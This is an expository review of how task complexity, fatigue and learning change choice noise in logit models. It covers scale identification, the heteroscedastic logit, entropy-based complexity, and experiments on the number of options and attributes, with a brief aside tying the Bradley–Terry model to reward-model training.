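# How Task Complexity, Fatigue and Learning Change the Noise in Repeated Choices

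## Choice noise, utility scale and the heteroscedastic logit model

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a set. Economists, transport planners and health researchers fit these models to data on people's choices to estimate how much people value a shorter commute, a cleaner lake or a milder side effect. The data often come from a stated-choice experiment, a survey in which people make hypothetical choices between options described by attributes. Each question is one choice task, and one person may complete ten or twenty in a sitting.

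Suppose a person answers twenty tasks, each asking her to choose between two flats to rent that differ in rent, size and commute. Even if her tastes stay the same throughout, her answers will vary in ways those tastes do not explain, and she might well switch if the fourth task came back as the seventeenth. She may have misread a rent, hurried, or found the two flats about equally good. She may also have reacted to something the researcher never recorded, such as a street name that reminded her of a noisy road. Researchers call all of this noise. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe it as the impact of factors outside the model relative to the impact of factors inside it. On that description, a person with firm views about something the survey left out looks as erratic as a person who has stopped paying attention.

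The noise may change over the twenty tasks, since some tasks are harder than others, she gets used to the format, and she may later get tired. Because of how noise enters the model, an analyst who assumes it is constant may mistake a change in noise for a change in how much she cares about rent or commuting.

### Utility plus noise

Random utility theory gives each option i a utility made of two parts:

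Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

The systematic part, V, adds up the attributes of the option, each multiplied by a taste weight: Vᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … The random part, ε, is the noise. The person picks the option with the highest total, V + ε. If she is choosing between flats A and B, she picks A when the utility gap, V_A − V_B, is larger than ε_B − ε_A. The smaller the gap between the two flats, the more often noise leads her to pick the one with the lower V.

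To turn this into a probability, the analyst has to assume a distribution for ε. The logit model takes the ε's to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. One number, the scale μ, governs its width:

error variance = π² / (6μ²)

Doubling the scale halves the standard deviation of the noise and divides its variance by four. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, get from here to the choice probability by a short argument. Multiply every utility in the task by μ. The ranking of the options does not change, so the choice does not change either, but the noise terms με now have a scale of exactly 1, whatever μ was. What remains is the standard logit model with μV in place of V:

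P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

Bierlaire shows in *Note on the scale parameter* that as the scale μ shrinks towards zero, the probability of choosing each of J options approaches 1/J and the attributes stop mattering. The best option becomes certain to be chosen as μ grows without limit. Between these extremes, μ measures choice consistency, which is how closely choices follow one stable set of taste weights.

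### Why choices reveal only a product

With two options, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × gap)). The table gives the probability of picking the better option for three scales and three utility gaps.

| Scale μ | Error variance | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.58 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

In the middle column, the same gap of 1 produces 62%, 73% or 88%, depending only on the noise. Along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, three different gaps all produce 73%. A researcher who observes 73% therefore cannot tell which cell it came from, and another thousand answers would only make the estimate of 73% more precise.

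The same holds for each taste weight. Since V is a weighted sum of attributes, every weight β appears in μV as μβ, and the choices reveal only that product. Analysts usually set μ to 1. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, remark that this "normalisation" is just another way of saying that one estimates the product. Bierlaire warns anyone who applies a fitted model to a new setting that the scale exists even though the data do not identify it. If people in the new setting choose with more noise, the old coefficients will predict that they choose the option with the highest V more often than they do.

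When one group's coefficients are all half the size of another's, two accounts fit the choices equally well. The first group may care half as much about every attribute, or it may have the same tastes and noise with twice the standard deviation. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, call the two statements observationally equivalent. Utility has no unit of its own, so in this model "caring half as much about everything" only has meaning relative to the noise. Only evidence from outside the choices, such as response times or questions with a known best answer, might favour one account over the other.

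### Letting the scale vary

What choices can reveal, under a further assumption, is how scale differs between one condition and another. The heteroscedastic logit makes scale a function of observed features of the task or the person:

μ = exp(θ'z)

Here z is a list of features and θ a list of coefficients, one for each feature. The features can include the number of options, the task's position in the sequence, a measure of effort such as response time, and attribute overlap, where two or more options have the same level of an attribute and respondents don't need to compare them on it. They can also include an overall index of complexity such as entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely to be chosen. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a study of how Dutch respondents value states of health, includes task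 sequence and task type in z and interprets the resulting differences in variance as differences in behaviour, not preference. This interpretation is reasonable, but it is an assumption that the data do not establish.

The exponential keeps the scale positive whatever values θ takes. If θ is negative, scale falls and noise rises as the feature increases. Suppose z counts the tasks already answered and θ is −0.07. After ten tasks the scale has dropped to exp(−0.7), or about 0.5, and a utility gap of 1 that gave a 73% chance of choosing the better option on the first task now gives 62%. The sign convention differs between literatures. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, use the probit version of the model, which assumes normally distributed noise, and write the exponential for the standard deviation of that noise, so a positive coefficient there means more noise.

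The features in z must describe the task or the person, not a single option, because multiplying every utility in a task by μ preserves the ranking only if μ is the same for all the options in that task.

Keele and Park note that the variance part of the model also cannot contain a constant, because it would multiply every taste weight by the same amount and could not be estimated separately from them. Leaving it out fixes the scale at 1 for a task in which every z is zero. If z counts completed tasks, that is the first task, so the taste weights are in units of first-task noise, and exp(θ'z) gives the scale of any later task only relative to the first.

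### The assumption that identifies θ

Even the ratio depends on shared tastes. Say an analyst compares early tasks with late ones and fits a separate logit to each half. With three attributes, that yields six coefficients. If early and late tasks share their taste weights, the model has four unknowns, three weights and one relative scale, and six numbers are enough to estimate them with two left over as a check. The check is that all three coefficients shrink or grow by the same proportion. If tastes may differ freely between the halves, there are seven unknowns for six numbers, and any θ at all will fit, because the weights can adjust to make up for it. (Strictly, holding a single weight constant would be enough, but then the answer depends entirely on which weight the analyst picks.)

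If the late coefficients for rent, size and commute are each half of the early ones, the change matches a pure fall in scale. If the rent coefficient instead keeps 90% of its early value while the other two keep 30%, the respondent has probably started to choose on rent alone, and a single scale factor would average over this change in what drives her choices.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, set out the usual way to test this. The analyst fits separate models to the two samples, then a pooled model with common taste weights and scale, then a pooled model in which only the scale may differ. If this last model fits about as well as the separate models, the analyst concludes that the two samples have the same preferences and differ in noise.

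Two groups can pass the proportionality check even when they do not share the same tastes, as Davis and colleagues show. They took a survey of 318 people on ways to offset damage to marine wildlife and separated out 68 respondents who appeared to have chosen at random. Random choices produce coefficients near zero, but so does any set of taste weights when the scale is small enough, so the check has little basis for rejecting equal tastes. In a further simulation with 5,000 replications, they paired a sample that weighed up the attributes with one that chose at random, and again found that an analyst could mistake the two for people with the same tastes. A very low scale together with a passed test may therefore mean that people followed their tastes noisily or that their choices expressed no tastes at all. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale factor alongside the rescaled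 coefficients, which at least lets readers see the near-zero values.

Some researchers try to estimate differences in scale between people without observed variables to explain them, by letting scale vary randomly across people. Fiebig and colleagues fitted models of this kind to ten data sets. In all ten, the models scored better than the usual model with normally distributed tastes on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Hess and Rose reply that the gain in fit comes from more flexible distributions and does not show that the models have isolated scale. Hess and Train give an example from the purchase of household appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to low-interest loans, while buyers who dislike debt want the rebate and not the loan. If the estimated correlation between the weights on rebates and loans is 0.3, researchers cannot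 tell how much of it comes from each of these tendencies and how much from some buyers making noisier choices overall.

Hess and Rose partly exempt models that tie scale to measurable features, which are the models relevant to task difficulty and position. In such a model, taste differences that the analyst left out can still appear as differences in scale. For example, if the people who take longest over a task also care less about every listed attribute, longer response times will seem to lower the scale.

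### Bias, and what survives it

In ordinary linear regression, uneven noise makes the usual standard errors wrong but does not bias the estimates. Suppose our respondent states, in euros, how much extra rent she would pay for a balcony and for a lift, and her answers about the lift are twice as noisy. Her average answer still converges to the true value in both cases, but the lift estimate is less precise.

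Choices behave differently because noise changes the choice probabilities. Suppose a balcony and a lift each add exactly 1 to utility. In the easy tasks, at scale 1, the flats differ only in the balcony, and she picks the one with it 73% of the time. In the hard tasks, at scale 0.5, they differ only in the lift, and she picks the one with it 62% of the time. An ordinary logit, which assumes a single scale, will give a weight of 1 for the balcony and 0.5 for the lift. She will seem to care twice as much about balconies, although the whole difference comes from noise. Keele and Park explain that the mean and variance of a continuous outcome can be identified separately, but those of a yes-or-no outcome cannot.

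The example is extreme because each attribute appears at only one noise level. The harm in practice depends on how closely the noise varies with the attributes, and Swait and Adamowicz note that the bias grows when the same variables drive both utility and variance. Ginker and Lieberman (2016), in *Robustness of Binary Choice Models to Conditional Heteroscedasticity*, study the opposite case, two-option choices in which the noise varies over time independently of the attributes. There the ordinary logit shrinks all the weights by a common factor. In their simulation the true weights were 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and with 5,000 observations the estimates averaged 0.22, 0.58 and 0.66, about 73% of the true value in each case. Predictions of which option was more likely to be chosen did not suffer. Their simulated attributes were normally distributed, which favors this result more than the few fixed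 levels in a typical stated-choice experiment do, so the shrinkage may be slightly less uniform in real data.

Analysts often prefer ratios of coefficients because the scale μ multiplies every coefficient and so cancels. Willingness to pay for a shorter commute, for example, is the commute coefficient divided by the rent coefficient. If these are −0.02 per minute and −0.01 per euro of monthly rent, a commuter will pay 2 euros a month to save a minute. If the scale is halved, the coefficients become −0.01 and −0.005, but the ratio is still 2. Biogeme's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example for a choice-modelling program, builds this into the model by fixing the cost coefficient at −1. Utility is then in units of currency, the other coefficients are willingness to pay, and the scale can be estimated.

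A ratio of weights is unaffected by scale only when both weights are multiplied by the same μ. In the balcony example, each weight was multiplied by a different μ, so the ratio came out at 2 instead of 1.

The heteroscedastic logit is the natural remedy, but estimating it reliably takes a lot of data. Keele and Park simulated the probit version with 1,000 observations and the correct variables in both the choice and variance equations. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% to 95% for an ordinary probit on data with constant noise. Their test was severe, since a one-unit rise in one of the variance variables multiplied the standard deviation of the noise by about seven. Still, a marginally significant θ from a small sample deserves some suspicion.

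### The Bradley–Terry model

When every task has exactly two options, the logit formula can be written with one score per option, s = μV:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and use it, for example, to rank players from match results. A reward model, which gives each AI response a numerical score, learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the scores until the formula, applied to the differences between them, fits those choices. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

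A score difference is again the product of scale and utility gap. A difference of 0.5 may come from a gap of 0.5 that people judged at scale 1, or a gap of 1 that they judged at scale 0.5. When each prompt has its own responses and perhaps its own scale, there are no shared taste weights to distinguish the two cases.

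## Theories of how complexity and effort change choice noise

The heteroscedastic logit lets scale depend on whatever features the analyst puts into z, but it does not explain why a feature should matter or in which direction. Economists and psychologists have proposed several conflicting explanations. Hard tasks might make people err more often, concentrate more, or stop weighing attributes and fall back on a rule of thumb.

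### Limited ability to choose

Heiner (1983), in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, starts from the gap between a person's competence and the difficulty of her problem. If she cannot reliably tell when an unusual action would help, she does better never to take it, even though it would sometimes be the best choice. A tenant who finds it hard to weigh commute against size might take the cheapest flat within half an hour of work. Heiner concludes that uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable. In the summary by Living Economics, a website on economic ideas, people limit themselves to fewer actions as uncertainty grows.

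This is nearly the opposite of noise, and later authors made the connection with error variance. The tenant's choices are orderly to anyone who knows her rule, but an analyst who doesn't know it and uses a model that adds up weighted attributes will mispredict some of them and treat the errors as noise. If her neighbours follow other rules, the pooled sample will look noisier still. Mazzotta and Opaluch (1995) tested this version of Heiner's idea by relating the complexity of hypothetical choices to the variance in a choice model, and found more noise in more complex choices.

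De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou (1994), in *Rational Choice under an Imperfect Ability to Choose*, make noise part of the theory itself. Their consumer cannot compare every feasible way of spending her money at once, so she moves step by step from her present allocation towards higher utility, making errors in inverse proportion to her ability to choose. They show that the textbook consumer is the special case with perfect ability. When the choice is between separate options, a person with no ability picks each equally often (μ = 0) and a person with perfect ability always picks the best (μ → ∞), so the scale μ can serve as a measure of ability. Two people with identical tastes may therefore choose very differently if their abilities differ.

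### The effort budget

In de Palma and colleagues' theory, ability belongs to the person. Swait and Adamowicz, whose derivation of the logit with varying scale appeared above, make it depend on the task as well, and on how hard the person tries. She faces K choice problems and has a fixed budget B of mental effort to divide among them:

E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K ≤ B

Effort works like the focus on a lens. With none, all the options look the same and she picks the best of J options with probability 1/J; with more, the differences between them become visible. Within one task the choice probabilities are those of a logit whose scale depends on effort E and complexity H:

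P(i) = exp(μ(E, H)·Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μ(E, H)·Vⱼ)

A consumer with a limited budget of effort spends it where it returns the most utility. Picking the right cola matters less than picking the right main course at dinner, so she gives the cola less thought. Effort she spends on one task is unavailable for the others. A larger budget does not guarantee more consistent choices in any given survey because, as Swait and Adamowicz point out, people with higher incomes might spend their effort elsewhere.

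Complexity then acts on scale along two paths:

dμ/dH = ∂μ/∂H + (∂μ/∂E) · (dE/dH)

The first term is negative because a harder task produces more errors at a given level of effort. The second term can be positive or negative because more effort always raises scale, but people may put more or less effort into a harder task. Under the theory, the total effect can therefore have either sign. If people try much harder as tasks get more difficult, their choices can become more consistent.

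Swait and Adamowicz draw on Keller and Staelin's (1987) research on information overload to suggest that as a choice becomes more complex, people at first exert more effort and decide better, but eventually their decisions start to deteriorate (an inverted U). Keller and Staelin distinguish the quantity of information about a set of products from its quality, meaning how useful it is for working out which product suits the buyer. Overload sets in when the harm from additional quantity outweighs the gain from additional quality.

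Meyer and Johnson (1989), in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*, dispute the original evidence for overload. They argue that Keller and Staelin's method could have produced similar results even if consumers had unlimited capacity to process information. But if effort does follow an inverted U, the scale of the logit should rise with complexity and then fall.

### Entropy as a measure of complexity

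Testing any of this requires a number for complexity. An analyst could count options and attributes, or measure how far apart the options lie. But distances require a common unit for euros and minutes, and they ignore how many options there are. Swait and Adamowicz use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H = −Σⱼ Qⱼ ln Qⱼ

Here Qⱼ is the predicted probability of choosing option j. If one option is certain to be chosen, entropy is zero. If all J options are equally likely, each term equals (1/J)·ln J, and the J terms add up to ln J, the maximum. For three flats, the maximum is 1.10. If the predicted probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, entropy is 0.64.

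The probabilities Q are of course what the model is supposed to estimate. Swait and Adamowicz get round this by computing them from the taste weights with the scale set to 1, and estimating the weights and the effect of entropy together. H then describes how close the contest would be for someone with these tastes and a standard amount of noise. The scale of the task follows from it:

μ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

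The squared term allows the curve to bend. It turns at H = −θ₁/(2θ₂). With θ₁ positive and θ₂ negative, scale rises to that point and then falls, as the inverted U requires. With the signs reversed, scale falls first and then rises, so error variance peaks in the middle. (The 1999 paper attaches these reversed signs to Keller and Staelin's hypothesis, apparently by a slip.)

The same attributes now affect both utility and variance, which is when an ordinary logit is most biased. A higher rent, for example, makes a flat less attractive and also changes how close the flats are in utility, which changes the scale for every flat in the task.

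### Ten data sets

Swait and Adamowicz fitted this model to ten data sets, four of market choices and six of stated choices. They chose these data sets partly because they already had them. They left effort out of the fitted model because they had no good measure of it and considered decision time a weak proxy. The test statistic in the table is twice the gain in log likelihood from letting scale vary with entropy. A value above 5.99 rejects constant variance at the 5% level. The turning points are computed from the published coefficients.

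| Data set | Type | Choices | Test statistic | Entropy at which fitted variance peaks | Variance over the observed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | Market | 1,641 | 136.6 | 0.39 | Falls |
| Canoeing sites | Market | 1,723 | 4.2 | – | No significant effect |
| Commuting in São Paulo | Market | 2,826 | 34.7 | 0.91 | Peaks |
| Courier services | Market | 1,670 | 82.6 | 0.66 | Peaks |
| Apartments | Stated | 567 | 14.5 | 0.31 | Peaks |
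| Moose-hunting sites | Stated | 832 | 18.8 | 0.35 | Falls |
| Orange juice | Stated | 1,120 | 88.8 | 0.54 | Peaks |
| Orange juice bundles | Stated | 2,909 | 0.5 | – | No significant effect |
| Camp sites, Atlantic | Stated | 8,463 | 24.2 | 0.39 | Falls |
| Camp sites, West | Stated | 13,955 | 10.3 | 0.46 | Falls |

Constant variance fails in eight of the ten cases, all except canoeing and juice bundles. Swait and Adamowicz attribute the canoeing result to too little variation in entropy, which ran only from 1.04 to 1.32 out of a possible 0 to 1.61. That explanation doesn't fit the juice bundles, where entropy covered almost the whole range.

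Of the remaining eight, variance peaks at intermediate entropy in four and falls steadily as entropy rises in the other four. But θ₁ is negative and θ₂ positive in all eight, so every fitted curve has the same shape, with variance peaking at an entropy between 0.31 and 0.91. Only the decline shows where the tasks had too few easy choices to cover the left side of the peak, as Swait and Adamowicz also suggest.

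For orange juice, θ₁ is −3.225 and θ₂ is 2.963. At an entropy of 0.75, the exponent is −3.225 × 0.75 + 2.963 × 0.5625 = −0.75, so scale is about 0.47. At 1.25, the exponent is 0.60 and scale is about 1.82, which makes the error variance 15 times smaller than at 0.75. If one juice is better than another by one unit of utility, the odds of choosing the better one are 1.6 to 1 at an entropy of 0.75 and about 6 to 1 at 1.25. The model implies that shoppers in this survey were far more discerning when the four options were close together.

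The effect is smaller for the Atlantic camp sites, where scale never falls below 0.98 and would reach only 1.35 at the highest entropy that six options allow. With more than 8,000 choices, even this mild curve is statistically significant.

A few years earlier, the same two researchers had found the opposite shape. Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, predicted that variance would be lowest at moderate complexity, in line with the inverted U. They fitted this curve to six stated-choice studies, along with terms for the entropy each respondent had accumulated over earlier tasks. Analyzing each study separately, they could reject constant variance at the 5% level in two and fell just short in two more. When they pooled the six studies and assumed the same response to entropy in all of them, scale peaked, and variance was therefore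 lowest, at an entropy of about 1.0, plus or minus 0.2. Scale was about 16% higher there than in a task with an obvious winner.

Both papers use the moose-hunting survey, and an ordinary logit has the same log likelihood, −692.9, in each, so the choices are presumably the same. Yet θ₁ and θ₂ are 2.04 and −1.74 in the 1996 paper and −2.06 and 2.90 in the 1999 paper. The most likely reason is that the papers calculate entropy differently. In 1996 Swait and Adamowicz gave every attribute equal weight when predicting the probabilities Q, whereas in 1999 they used the estimated taste weights.

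Equal weights do not come from the choices the model is trying to explain, but they may rate the options in a task as nearly equal when respondents saw one as clearly better. Swait and Adamowicz reported that better weights hardly mattered, because they improved the log likelihood by only 0.1% and 0.2% in two studies. But entropy itself improved it by only 0.12% for the Atlantic camp sites. The direction of the finding can depend on the choice of weights, so it does not settle whether complexity makes people more or less consistent.

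### More effort, or options of nearly equal utility

Swait and Adamowicz offer two explanations for why variance would fall as entropy rises. People may put more effort into harder tasks, or the options may become so similar in utility that people also perceive their utilities as nearly identical, which leaves less room for error.

The effort explanation is hard to reconcile with the effort budget it assumes, because people on a budget should put effort where it helps most, and it helps little in a near-tie. If two flats differ in utility by d, choosing by coin toss loses d/2 on average compared with always finding the better flat, so the benefit of thinking shrinks with d. Someone who divided her effort well would save it for choices where the difference is large enough to matter but not obvious. She might still work hard on near-ties if she has to study the flats to discover that they are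 about equally good.

When two options have similar utilities, an ordinary logit already predicts nearly random choices. A fall in error variance is a separate effect and needs its own explanation, which could be shared errors. If a respondent misjudges how much she would enjoy a balcony, and both flats have one, the mistake shifts both utilities equally and cancels out. But this works only for flats with similar attributes. A cheap flat far from the centre and an expensive central one may have equal utility but nothing in common, so the errors won't cancel. Entropy is the same in both cases, though most people would find the second comparison harder. Recent economic research on comparison complexity examines this distinction.

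Market data add another ambiguity, because entropy may measure a hunter's expertise as well as the difficulty of his choice. In their 1996 paper, Swait and Adamowicz also analysed where the moose hunters had actually gone. Some hunters knew of as many as 13 sites, so entropy reached 2.57, and scale rose with entropy over the whole range. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that hunters who know many sites are also more experienced.

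### The limit for pairs

With only two options the problem becomes worse, because entropy carries no information beyond the utility gap. Call the gap d = V_A − V_B. With the scale set to 1, the predicted probability of choosing A is q = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and entropy is

H(d) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Swapping A and B turns q into 1 − q and leaves H unchanged, so only the size of the gap matters. Entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, at a gap of zero, and sinks towards zero as the gap grows. Putting this into the scale function gives

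P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(d))), where g(d) = d · exp(θ₁H(d) + θ₂H(d)²)

On the right-hand side, only d describes the task. For illustration, the next table applies the orange juice coefficients to pairs, although the original tasks had four options.

| Utility gap | Entropy | Scale | Better option chosen | Same gap at constant scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 71% | 88% |
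| 4 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 96% | 98% |

Two models can explain the fourth column. In one, choices follow a logit whose noise depends on complexity. In the other, the noise is the same in every task, but the response curve does not have the logit's shape and passes through 60%, 71% and 96%. As long as g rises steadily with d, as it does here, both models predict the same probability for every pair, so more data cannot distinguish them. The logit's curve was itself an assumption, and in pairs the entropy terms can only bend it.

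To learn from pairs whether complexity changes noise, a researcher needs a measure of complexity that can vary while the gap between the two options stays the same. Attribute overlap, a task's position in the sequence and the time a person takes are all such measures. The comparisons that train reward models are usually pairs, so the same limit applies to inferring their difficulty from how evenly people's answers split.

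With three or more options, the model's predictions differ from those of an ordinary logit. In an ordinary logit, the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available, but they do if scale depends on entropy. Suppose A is one unit better than B and a third option C is exactly as good as B. With the orange juice coefficients, adding C raises entropy from 0.58 to 0.98 and raises the odds of A over B from 1.5 to about 2.1. It is strange for added complexity to make the choice between A and B less noisy, and this is a reason not to apply the coefficients to tasks with a different number of options. Swait and Adamowicz report that the number of options was fixed in each of the six stated-choice studies, so entropy varied only with the utilities. DeShazo and Fermo's experiments vary the number directly.

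Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) arrive at a similar dependence from evidence that the brain represents value with noise. In their model, a person divides the value of every option by a factor that depends on the whole choice set before noise is added. A larger factor shrinks the values relative to the noise and makes mistakes more likely. This division makes scale vary with the choice set without the need for entropy or an effort budget.

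### When complexity changes the decision rule

All the models so far assume that people keep weighing the same attributes in the same proportions, with more or less noise. A change of scale can't represent Heiner's tenant, who has dropped size from her decision altogether. It also can't represent people who avoid the choice. Tversky and Shafir (1992) found that when options are hard to compare, some people put off deciding or stay with a default. In a survey with a "neither" option, that would make "neither" more popular but wouldn't necessarily make the remaining choices noisier.

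Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, developed this rival account themselves. They assumed that a respondent is in one of several decision states in each task. Each state has its own taste weights but the same noise scale. The probability of being in a state depends on the entropy of the current task and the entropy accumulated over earlier ones. Researchers cannot observe the states directly, so they infer them from the pattern of choices.

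The 280 shoppers made 3,942 choices, each facing up to 16 tasks about frozen orange juice that differed in brand, grade, sweetness, package size and price. A model with three states fitted best. In one state, shoppers used all five kinds of information. In another, they attended to a few features, such as the package size of one brand and most of the attributes of the generic juice. In the simplest, they relied mainly on brand and sweetness. Once entropy rose above about 0.6, shoppers became less likely to use all the information and more likely to be in the simplest state. Accumulated entropy had the same effect, so the shoppers seemed to simplify as the survey went on.

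These differences do not look like changes in scale, because the weights change by very different proportions. For Minute Maid, one of the brands, the weight on price is −0.79 in the state that uses all the information and −1.00 in the simplest state, an increase in magnitude of about a quarter. The weight on sweetness goes from −0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to −5.71. A model in which only the scale varied would not have shown that avoiding sweetened juice dominated the decision in the simplest state.

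The gains in fit also favour changing weights. One of the six studies in the 1996 paper appears to use the same survey, with 280 people and 16 tasks. In that study, letting noise vary with current and accumulated entropy lowered the Akaike criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, by 1.4 points. In the other analysis, going from one set of taste weights to three lowered it by 183. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two analyses start from somewhat different basic models. Some of the larger gain must also come from ordinary differences in taste between shoppers, which three sets of weights can pick up whether or not those differences are related to complexity.

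The evidence for switching is also indirect. Swait and Adamowicz modelled how likely each state was at each point in the survey, not whether a given shopper moved from one to another, and they say their results suggest switching. In the version they published later, *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice* (2001), they describe preferences changing in the aggregate.

Such a change may not show up in how well a model predicts. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes and traced how they chose. When people used rules that did not trade attributes off against each other, the estimated logit weights shifted with the size of the set, as Johnson and Meyer had expected. They had also expected the logit to predict less accurately, but its accuracy did not fall.

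Noise and decision rules can also change together. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* found that complexity and the time people took to decide were related to the error in their choices, their decision strategies and the systematic part of utility. It proposes a logit model in which complexity can affect more than the error term.

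## Experiments that vary the number of options, the attributes and their overlap

Entropy is calculated from estimated utilities, so even small errors in the taste weights cause errors in the measured complexity of each task. Counting the options or attributes avoids this problem. Researchers can also vary these counts across versions of the same survey and give different versions to different people, which is the most direct way to find out whether a seventh option or a fifth attribute makes choices noisier.

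Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose between tasks with three, four or six options. Thirty percent chose the largest sets, and those whose earlier choices were least noisy were the most likely to do so. Comparing the groups without accounting for this self-selection would wrongly suggest that six options make people more consistent.

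If researchers assign the versions at random, the groups are alike on average in tastes, ability and patience, and any difference in their choices beyond chance comes from the design. This difference is the design's total effect, including the extra effort some people make when a task looks hard and the shortcuts others take. But random assignment doesn't show that the difference is one of scale. Even if both groups start with the same tastes, a long list of attributes can lead one group to ignore the last few, so the taste weights behind the choices can differ as well as the scale.

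### Amount and arrangement of information

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, varied both how much information a task contains and how it is spread across the options. Contu (2013), in *Essays on Choice Modeling*, reviews research on task complexity and gives the ranges as two to seven options in one study, six to nine in another, and seven to nine attributes. DeShazo and Fermo added three measures of arrangement and let all the measures jointly affect the scale of a heteroscedastic logit. Including them together avoids a common error. Surveys with more attributes usually also have more attributes that differ between the options, so an analyst who includes only one of these counts will attribute the effect of both to it.

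| Measure | Effect of an increase on error variance |
|---|---|
| Number of options | Falls up to three options, then rises |
| Number of attributes | Rises |
| Number of attributes that differ between options | Rises considerably |
| Average correlation of attribute levels across options | Rises considerably |
| Spread of that correlation | Rises considerably |

Only the number of options, J, has an effect that changes direction. A squared term can represent this, as it did for entropy:

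ln μ = θ₁J + θ₂J² + effects of the other measures

The peak again lies at −θ₁/(2θ₂), so a peak at three options means that θ₁ is −6 times θ₂. Because a quadratic is symmetrical around its peak, a peak at three also implies that people choose as consistently from two options as from four. The estimate of three must come from the study with two to seven options, because the other study started at six.

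The two correlation measures are harder to interpret. Taken literally, a high correlation would mean that the flats are good and bad on the same attributes, which should make them easier to compare. But Contu also calls the first measure "mean dispersion", which suggests that it measures how far apart the good and bad levels within an option are. The sign makes sense on that reading, because a flat with a very low rent and a terrible commute is harder to judge than one that is middling on both.

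DeShazo and Fermo are also known for finding that complexity significantly affects welfare estimates, meaning the money value that analysts attach to a change. There are two ways this can happen. Ratios of taste weights are biased if the noise varies with the attributes, as in the example of the balcony and the lift. And some welfare measures contain the scale directly. Economists value access to a set of options at

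(1 / μα) · ln Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

where α is the weight on one euro. Suppose α is 0.01 and a second flat, exactly as good as the first, comes onto the market. The formula values this at ln 2 / (μα), which is 69 euros a month at scale 1 and 139 euros at scale 0.5. The noisier the choices, the more the extra flat seems to be worth, because the formula treats all noise as unrecorded taste and a second flat gives the renter another chance to find something she likes. If the noise came from confusion about a complicated survey, much of that value is spurious.

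### Five design dimensions in Chile and Britain

In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) applied experimental design at two levels in a survey about travel in Chile. The upper level systematically varied five dimensions, so their effects can be estimated separately. These were the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels and the number of tasks. The lower level set the travel times and costs of each option.

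All five affected error variance. In Contu's summary, the number of attributes, which varied from four to six, had the largest effect, followed by the number of options and then the range of the levels. The number of levels had a third of the effect of the number of attributes, and the number of tasks had the smallest effect. As in DeShazo and Fermo's results, the effect of the number of options was curved.

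Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on willingness to pay, which is expected if complexity shrinks all the taste weights by the same factor, since the factor then cancels. This doesn't rule out effects that differ in direction from one setting to another. Contu reports that Rose and colleagues (2009) found that more options raised values of travel time in Australia and Taiwan but lowered them in Chile. An average over the three countries might show no effect, even though changing the number of options would change the estimate in each one.

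In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010), Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Britain, giving different respondents designs of different complexity. The effects on scale were smaller than they had expected, and some of the more complex designs produced a higher scale. They concluded that people cope adequately with large numbers of attributes, options and tasks.

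One possible reason, which they mention as an argument against very simple surveys, is that these leave out things people care about. A tenant who sees only the rent and size of two flats may guess at the commute, and her guesses will vary from task to task. Listing the commute would remove that noise. But the evidence for this is poor. Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007) found that choices became more consistent when the survey left out relevant attributes.

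The curved effect of the number of options is a better explanation. If scale peaks at three or more options, going from two to three makes a task longer and the choices less noisy. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, let scale depend on the number of options and the number of tasks and found that five options and six tasks was the best combination. According to Contu, their tasks had 3 to 12 options, including one to buy nothing, so the five options may be four products plus the option to buy nothing.

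The difference between an optimum of three options and one of five doesn't mean much. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so choices from 12 options affect where the fitted peak lies, and a survey that stopped at 7 could give a different peak. The curve is also flat near its peak. Arentze and colleagues (2003), whom Contu also covers, found no significant difference between two and three options, which is consistent with a peak at two, at three or between them.

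An additional option may help because a respondent who likes neither of two flats may pick almost at random, while a third may clearly suit her. But a logit with constant scale already predicts easier choices when one option is clearly better, so this explains a rise in scale only if the model omits part of what made the third flat suitable.

### Four kinds of difficulty in a yogurt survey

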